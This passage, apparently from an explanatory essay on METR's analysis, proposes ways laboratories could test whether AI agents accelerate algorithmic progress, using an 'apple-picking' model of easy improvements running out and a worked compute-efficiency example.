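A more direct test would compare two equally efficient programs, one improved only by people and the other partly by an agent. If efficiency is all that matters, a new run of that agent should improve both programs equally. In the apple-picking example, the agent would find three times as many improvements in the program that only people had worked on.

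Laboratories could also look at what happens after an agent stalls. If people go on improving the program at their old rate, the jump was temporary. If they improve it faster because they use AI, then AI has multiplied their productivity. And if doubling the number of agents keeps producing as much progress as doubling the number of people, agents have become replacements for people. METR considers the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of its analysis of this feedback.

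A temporary jump wouldn't by itself confirm the apple-picking model, because progress can also stall when AI improves only some parts of training. If two parts each take half of the training compute and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, training still needs 55% as much compute as before. To tell which explanation is right, a laboratory could assign people to the part where the agents stalled. If people find further improvements there, the agents had reached the limit of their ability, but if they find none, that part may have little left to improve.
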